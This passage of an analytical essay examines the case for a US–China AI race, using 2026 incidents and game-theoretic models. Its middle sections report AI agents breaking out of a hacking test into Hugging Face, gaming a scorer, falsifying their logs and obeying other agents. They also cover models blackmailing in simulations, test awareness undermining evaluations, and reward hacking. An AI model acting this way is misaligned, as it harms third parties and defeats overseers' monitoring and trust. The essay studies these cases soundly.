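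Defenders of the race argument cannot simply adopt this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI. Their main protection against catastrophe is to stop AI systems from gaining too much power, but a government that wants AI to win wars would give it power on purpose. A secret military project also has no customers to lose and no regulator who might revoke its licence. Treating AI as a normal technology that spreads gradually makes premise 3 more plausible, but it also makes premise 2 less plausible, because it is then hard to see how being first by a few months could lead to world domination.

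### Who is responsible, and who the owner is

Some critics think the debate about AI as an agent lets companies off too easily. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures important issues. TechCentral.ie describes reports that an AI escaped containment as "very flattering to OpenAI". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the Hugging Face agents as a series of "AI civilisations". She thought OpenAI had encouraged such language.

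They are right that people made the important choices. OpenAI acknowledges that it reduced its models' safeguards for a test of their hacking abilities. Calling the models "rogue" makes them sound powerful and suggests that OpenAI was merely unlucky.

But someone can be responsible for a thing they can't control. Morris was responsible for his worm and couldn't stop it. The owner of a pet tiger is responsible for whatever it does because everyone knows that a tiger may act on its own. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, object to the word "rogue" but still warn that AI systems pose risks. Blaming the company gives it a reason to be careful, but care may not be enough to control the system.

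The gun comparison also assumes an owner, and "the United States" is too vague a description of who that would be. Katzke and Futerman point out that a few people would control a superintelligence, perhaps at one company or in one part of the national security establishment. If it could overpower foreign armies, it could help those people seize power at home. We want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and for the same reason a democracy might want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. A gun can't refuse its user, so an AI that was just as obedient would be dangerous too. But if an AI can refuse, its developers have to make sure it judges correctly when to do so.

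### The charge of inconsistency

Some of the people who warn most loudly that AI may escape control also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, thinks this is a contradiction. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats the same systems as "obedient instruments of familiar nation-states" when he turns to China. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply halt development while China continues, but he asks why AI strong enough to sweep away every other kind of national power would remain under American control.

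In the passage that Bauschard quotes from the September essay, Amodei is more careful than the accusation suggests. He writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. So he considers both that China might lose control of its AI and that it might keep control. Either would be bad for the United States, so he can fear both without contradicting himself.

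The weaker part of the sentence is Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks. This is a version of the control assumption. His best defence is that control is a matter of degree and depends on who builds the system and how carefully. A developer is more likely to keep control if it has good tests, strong security and time to use them. Someone can therefore believe that control is difficult and still want the more careful developer to build the system first. In an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Amodei said that his worries about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

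This defence is coherent, but it requires American developers to be both more careful than Chinese ones and careful enough to keep AI under control. In Grace's thin-ice analogy, someone who sprints more carefully than Bob can still fall through. Chhabra's complaint that Chinese companies seldom publish tests for misaligned behaviour is some evidence that American developers are more careful. It doesn't show that they are careful enough, and the best-known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies.

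The defence also supports a different conclusion from the race argument. If care is what makes an American lead better, going as fast as possible would use up the time that care requires. Amodei seems to accept this, since he now wants American companies to slow down as much as their lead allows.

Other arguments depend on two meanings of "control". The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* denies that AI is merely a new tool but concludes that the West must keep "control over the direction of this technology". Winning a race could let a government decide which companies get chips and which models they may release, without letting it control what a very capable model does.

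Trump calls loss of control a hoax, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to him. But if he is wrong, his position includes nothing to limit the damage.

### Whether a decisive lead makes control harder

Katzke and Futerman go further than Bauschard and argue that premise 2 makes premise 3 less likely. If AI strengthened a country's forces gradually, rivals could build their own AI and keep up, or see defeat coming and intervene. A decisive advantage would therefore have to come from a sudden jump in capability, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up AI research. But a sudden jump would also make AI hardest to control, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a vastly more capable one, and developers would have very little time to invent new methods.

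By METR's figures, the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If progress became ten times faster, it would double about every 11 days. If a safety team then took a month to test a new model, the newest model at the end of that month could handle tasks nearly seven times as long as the tested model could. The developer could wait for the results, but would then lose some of the speed that was supposed to produce the advantage.

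A failure of control would also be worse, because a system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could probably defeat those of the country that built it.

The argument is convincing that fast development is riskier than slow development, but it doesn't show that the risk is high in absolute terms. Katzke and Futerman write that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they end the argument by calling its probability high. If a slow approach carried a risk of one in a thousand, a fast one could be ten times as dangerous and still leave a 99 percent chance of keeping control. Many of the researchers in Grace's survey would start from a much higher figure, but the speed of development isn't enough to justify one.

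A country might also pull away gradually, without a sudden jump. Katzke and Futerman concede this but think it unlikely, because rivals would notice in time and gradual advances spread across borders. The second reason fits the evidence so far, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. The first is weaker, because AI research can speed up without giving foreign governments an obvious moment to act. Chips also spread less easily than ideas, so a country with many more chips might pull ahead by running many more copies of similar models. A gradual lead would leave more time for safety work than a sudden jump would.

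A country might also gain its advantage from narrower systems. Software that only located submarines would be much more like a gun, because people would still decide whether to attack. But that software alone wouldn't be enough for a disarming first strike, which Fearon thinks is very unlikely to work.

Aschenbrenner's solution is for the United States to build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman doubt that China would allow this. If China expected to lose, it might attack the American project, and if it expected to have a good chance of winning, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. They add that China might steal the research instead, which would shrink the lead. But if China waited to copy the finished system, as Mueller suggests it might, the United States could have several months for safety work without a war. It would still have to choose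 to slow down, and in September 2026 Trump refused a request to do something similar.

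## How far developers control the AI systems they have now

There is no superintelligence on which to test the control assumption, but developers can find out how well they control their current systems, as several did by accident in 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents did

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use it to retrieve hidden text, called the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. It wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it left out the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking.

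Some of the exercises were impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible exercise left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they began to reply. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

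Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they came to believe from it that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. They set out to fool this scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how it worked. In fact, OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

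In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. They also misused accounts at other companies. By July 19 they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the incident to argue for pacing but acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

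OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity, and the people on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. A week later the agents' traffic crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the leaders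 responsible for the response still didn't understand that agents were talking to each other.

### What the agents knew, and what they had learned

The agents understood what OpenAI wanted. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

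Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions, which developers rely on to learn what their agents did. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7 percent succeeded, though only in small trials. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to hide from people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries the investigators found in the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

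OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident, agents probed their surroundings without authorisation more and more often. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams and message each other through an official tool. It believes this habit of working together spread to situations where agents were supposed to work alone.

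The desire for a good score doesn't explain everything the agents did, because some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something about the scorer. One agent still had a very large budget for its task when the others asked it to end its run early for an experiment. It wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own prospects were already poor.

Agents also took orders from each other too readily. One stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could be manipulated. An army would have to worry about the same weakness, because an enemy could send its agents such messages. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models.

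OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but also an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It has some evidence that its ordinary safeguards would have helped. When OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

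This gives the control assumption some support, since it suggests that OpenAI had useful tools and failed to apply them. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and staff who received an alert in June let the test continue. A government that wanted AI for cyberattacks would also have to leave out the filters against hacking, as OpenAI did, although it could keep the monitors.

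In their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. The rest ran on an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't question.

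### Incidents at other developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company running the tests.

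The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

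Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The revised view seems right for Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop. It is less clearly right for a model that mistakes a live system for an exercise, though Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone too far whether or not it had made that mistake.

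Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and found no resulting harm. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May and stopped once it identified them as real. Meta had a similar incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases, across the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

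Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A failure that rare would hardly matter in a product that people used a few hundred times, but developers now start tens of thousands of agents at once. Such rates also measure only how often an agent misbehaves by itself. In the Hugging Face incident in July, one agent's message drew in hundreds of others, most of which might have done nothing wrong alone.

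### How often models misbehave in tests

Anthropic's results improved sharply later in the year. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 inside it. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

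The fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent is the best single piece of evidence that developers can make capable models easier to control. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. In a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

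Suspicion weakens a test because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, misbehaves at rate *a* when it is suspicious, and at rate *b* when it isn't. The tester observes

r = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

With *s* at 96 percent and *r* at 3.1 percent, *b* could be anything from zero to about 78 percent. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tests and a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it is. But it shows that a low overall rate can be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use, where it may have less reason to suspect a test. Testers can examine separately the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but there may be few of them, and a model can suspect something without writing it down.

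Treating a situation as a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 published its malicious software on the real internet because it mistook its environment for a simulation. A model that too readily treats situations as tests may do real harm by acting as if nothing it does has consequences.

None of these tests shows that the models have secret ambitions. Researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman and colleagues (2026) built realistic office-like tasks in which an agent could gain by scheming, for example by avoiding replacement or acquiring resources. They varied the incentives and the agent's instructions, and found very little scheming even when the incentives were strong. They could produce high rates by adding instructions written to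 encourage scheming, but these rates were fragile. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59 percent to 3 percent.

That study came out in March, before OpenAI began the training runs behind the July incident, so it can't show how the newer models would behave. Its result is still consistent with that incident, in which the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying much too hard to pass a test and wrote openly about it. Anthropic also saw no sign in its three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. An owner might lose control of an AI that is only trying to finish its task, but someone reading its written reasoning would at least have a chance to notice.

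### Whether training can fix the problem

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) examined how models behave in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic has since described four more kinds of failure in simulations, including agents secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud.

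Anthropic then looked for training that would prevent such behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it on conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked better. Its misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though in those the AI itself had to choose. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

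The difference between the two methods matters more than the low score. Control over a very capable AI would have to hold in situations its developers never thought of, so training is most useful if its effects carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues show that this can happen, but not how far the effects carry over, because the fictional dilemmas are still much simpler than several days of work alongside a thousand other agents.

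Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that one kind of training failed to carry over. But if the successes are exceptions, a developer needs to know before releasing a model whether its training has generalized, and Anthropic can't yet determine this dependably. In its September follow-up, Anthropic called the field "unsettled science". It wrote that finding the most worrying behaviours before release "remains challenging" and that reward hacking, in which models earn rewards in unintended ways, gets harder to reduce as models advance.

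### Chinese models

There is much less evidence about Chinese models. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek's R1 chose blackmail in 79 percent of runs, somewhat less often than Claude Opus 4. This suggests that Chinese developers, who train their models in similar ways, face the same basic problem. But the result is old and comes from a simulation. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in 2026, they measured how well it could hack but did not test whether it would stay within its instructions.

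No Chinese developer seems to have published anything like OpenAI's technical report or let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts. This doesn't show that Chinese companies control their models better, because they may have had similar incidents and kept quiet or failed to notice. Google's incidents happened in May and became public in September, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't know until Anthropic told them. Chinese models may also have been too weak to do the same things. If so, that will probably change soon, since the best are only months behind and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities before long.

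Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which also makes the models harder to control. OpenAI could shut down its research model and keep the weights private, but a company can't recall weights it has already published, however badly the model turns out to behave.

### What this implies for superintelligence

The incidents of 2026 don't show that a superintelligence would escape control. OpenAI's agents had no plan to take over anything, and some willingly ended their own runs. OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, and by July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Companies also learn from such failures, and a more capable model may be better at understanding what people want. The internal Claude model that stopped when its target turned out to be real was the newest of the three, though Anthropic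 cautions that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

One finding does fit the worry that an AI with a harmless goal might still seek power. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining credentials and infrastructure. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. Still, many agents pursuing only a test score seem to have collected access because it might be useful later.

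Good behaviour by current models is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would act, because it only shows how a model acts while people can still check its work and switch it off. Engineers usually allow for untested conditions by adding a safety margin, but nobody knows how to measure a safety margin for obedience.

The evidence bears more directly on the years before superintelligence. OpenAI took a week to notice an attack that its own agents had started, even though the agents were discussing it openly in writing. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and adds that it "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since there were several warning shots that year. But this one was easy to notice only because the agents made little effort to hide from people, and a developer can't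 count on that from more capable agents. So, unlike a gun's owner, anyone who claims that the United States will control the AI it builds has to explain how monitoring and training will improve as fast as the models do.

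## When racing is rational if the technology may escape control

A government that doubts it could control a superintelligence might still have a reason to race. If China is going to build one anyway, American restraint wouldn't remove the danger, and China might manage to control it and use it against the United States. Whether this is a good reason depends on how likely loss of control is, how much a second racer adds to the risk, and how bad it would be to come second. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to weigh these factors.

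### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who argue for racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whether or not the other does the same. So both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. On this view, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. A promise to hold back is unreliable, because each country would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

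In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. In an AI race with this structure, each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. Joint restraint and a race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so the two sides can end up racing even though both would prefer restraint.

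The difference matters for premise 5, that the United States can't rely on an agreement. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties large enough to make cheating unattractive, while in a trust dilemma each side only needs enough confidence that the other is complying.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one wins the race and controls its AI, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −100. These payoffs are illustrative, not measured, and different numbers would move the thresholds below.

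If only one country races, it is certain to win, and its risk of losing control is *p*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk is *q*. The American expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability, are as follows. China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | −10 − 90*p* |
| United States races | 10 − 110*p* | −100*q* |

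If China holds back, racing beats restraint only when 10 − 110*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be below 7/110, or about 6.4 percent. The United States would get 3 without racing, so by racing it could gain only 7 more and would risk a far larger loss.

If China races, the United States does better by racing only when −100*q* is greater than −10 − 90*p*, that is, when *q* is below 0.10 + 0.9*p*. An even chance of winning therefore justifies at most about ten percentage points of extra risk.

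Small changes in the two risks produce quite different games:

| *p* | *q* | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 15% | −1 | −19 | −15 | Trust dilemma |
| 10% | 25% | −1 | −19 | −25 | Restraint is best, even alone |
| 5% | 20% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −20 | Chicken |

With risks of 5 and 10 percent, the race argument is right about the incentives, because each country does better by racing. But when both race, each ends up with −10 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. At 10 and 15 percent, neither country would race if it trusted its rival to hold back. At 10 and 25 percent, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than an even chance of winning is worth.

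The last row is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Here each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. A government in this position has a reason to announce publicly that it will never slow down, in the hope that its rival will. If both governments make this announcement and follow through, each gets −20.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nearly the same model but values joint restraint at zero. In its version, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent risk if it is 99 times as bad. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more. Their estimates are for AI in general, and either man might think that a careful American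 project would be safer. But anyone who puts the risk that high can't simply assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### "Better dead than red"

Some people would say that −10 badly understates what it would mean to lose to the Chinese Communist Party. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who believe, in the Cold War phrase, "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

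A greater fear of losing doesn't change the 6.4 percent threshold. A country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing, so the value of losing doesn't enter that comparison. It does change what the country should do if its rival races, and how sure it must be that its rival won't. Keeping *p* at 10 percent gives these results:

| Value of losing to a rival | Racing against a racer pays if *q* is below | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back, if *q* is 15% |
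|---|---|---|
| −10 | 19% | 50% |
| −50 | 44% | 85% |
| −100 | 100% | 92% |

If losing the race is scored at −50, a country no longer has reason to hold back alone when the risk of catastrophe is 10 or 25 percent, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. If losing is scored at −100, it is as bad as a catastrophe that strikes everyone, so a country should race if its rival does, unless catastrophe is certain.

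This helps resolve the LessWrong post's dispute with its main target, Hunter Ash. In the passage it quotes, Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas "making" AGI and "firing" it are the same action, and that the United States could not retaliate if China secretly built an AGI it could control. Ash concludes that mutual restraint fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post correctly replies that the fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But Ash is right that secret building is a serious problem. A country that is 85 percent sure that its rival will hold back should also hold back if losing is worth −10, but should race if losing is worth −100.

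Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic and think that ways of checking compliance could be enough even if they are far from perfect. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will. But they also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as no better than losing control, which corresponds to −100 in the worked example. With that value, the required confidence falls to 37 percent if *p* is 40 percent and *q* is 60 percent. It is 92 percent at the milder risks in the table, so their optimism depends on racing being very dangerous.

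They also describe a situation in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it should build. But this assumes the 20 percent is fixed. An agreement that lowered it below 10 percent would reverse the answer.

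Some people facing a dangerous enemy have ranked the outcomes differently. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, later said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

### How racing erodes safety

In the worked example, a country facing a racing rival should care about the gap between *p* and *q*. Nobody has measured this gap, but there are several reasons to expect two racers to be more dangerous than one.

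One reason is that racing leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it in their work, before a better one replaces it. Competitors are also likely to move people and computers from safety to making models more capable.

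Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's abilities stay within the range it knows how to handle. A test can indicate that the developer's next AI will exceed that range, but this helps only if the developer is willing to stop. OpenAI's staff let testing continue after the security alert in June 2026. There is no evidence that competition caused that decision, but a developer that fears losing has one more reason to make the same choice.

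Competition also encourages secrecy, because a developer that publishes a safety method may reveal how its models work, and one that admits a failure may help a competitor avoid it. Anthropic's removal of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment shows that competition between companies already has this effect. A national race would probably increase the secrecy, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. When developers keep this information secret, legislators and the public are also less able to judge the danger, and laws take time to write even when everyone has the facts.

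Finally, a second project might add to the risk of disaster. If both countries finish their systems and each independently has a 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance of at least one failure is 19 percent. In the worked example, that is the level of risk at which racing against a rival that is also racing stops being worthwhile.

The main counterargument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take seriously, is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower AI development would also slow their work. This is a good argument against stopping too early but a weaker one for racing, because researchers also need time with each model, and better models don't by themselves produce treaties or laws.

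The gap could still be small, because a country racing alone may hurry almost as much as two racers would, for fear that its rival will join in. In that case, holding back while the other country races would do little for safety.

### Why careful teams might cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead teams to take risks they would rather avoid. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

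A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity in the worked example is about 0.18 when losing is worth −10, and 1 when losing is worth −100.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it wins one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

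s = μ / (e·n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, a race between two teams ends in disaster half the time, and a race between five teams does so 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting precautions.

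Information has a more surprising effect. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if they know each other's too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. (At low enmity and low μ, however, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk if μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.)

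These results pose problems for both sides of the debate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions grow in proportion to its lead, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead leaves room for safety. But the model also implies that hostility (*e*) makes a race more dangerous, and an American leader who describes a Chinese victory as the end of freedom increases it. The finding about information seems to count against openness, but the model leaves out agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge secrecy can make harder to reach.

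### Why published models disagree

The best-known model from a national security think tank has a title that sounds like a verdict. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, found that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain conditions. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

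(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If being first is worth 80 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, the left side is 25 percent of 80, or 20. A cost below 20 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost above 20 gives a trust dilemma, which the RAND report calls a coordination game.

In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone, however large the danger, because the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, as if *q* equalled *p*. If it holds back while its rival accelerates, it gives up some of its chance of winning and makes nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues list the equal cost among the assumptions that later work could change.

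They also consider a longer contest in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Countries can then punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds. Relative to the final prize, ordinary returns count nine times as much when the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round as when it is 50 percent. So if careful development brings good returns in the meantime, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI looks distant. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds risks that build up over time and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

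Katzke and Futerman reach a firmer conclusion because they start from stronger assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They also count war and the concentration of power at home as dangers of racing, alongside loss of control. They say a "non-negligible" probability of such outcomes is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. But a risk can be non-negligible and still too small to deter racing. In the worked example, a country would still race at a 5 percent risk. Their wider list of dangers does help their case, because adding a 3 percent risk of an equally disastrous war would bring the total to 8 percent, and the country would no longer race.

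Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. Each country either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows it down. They chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, so it is an informed guess. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, the model has four results:

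- **Preemption:** both countries race.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.

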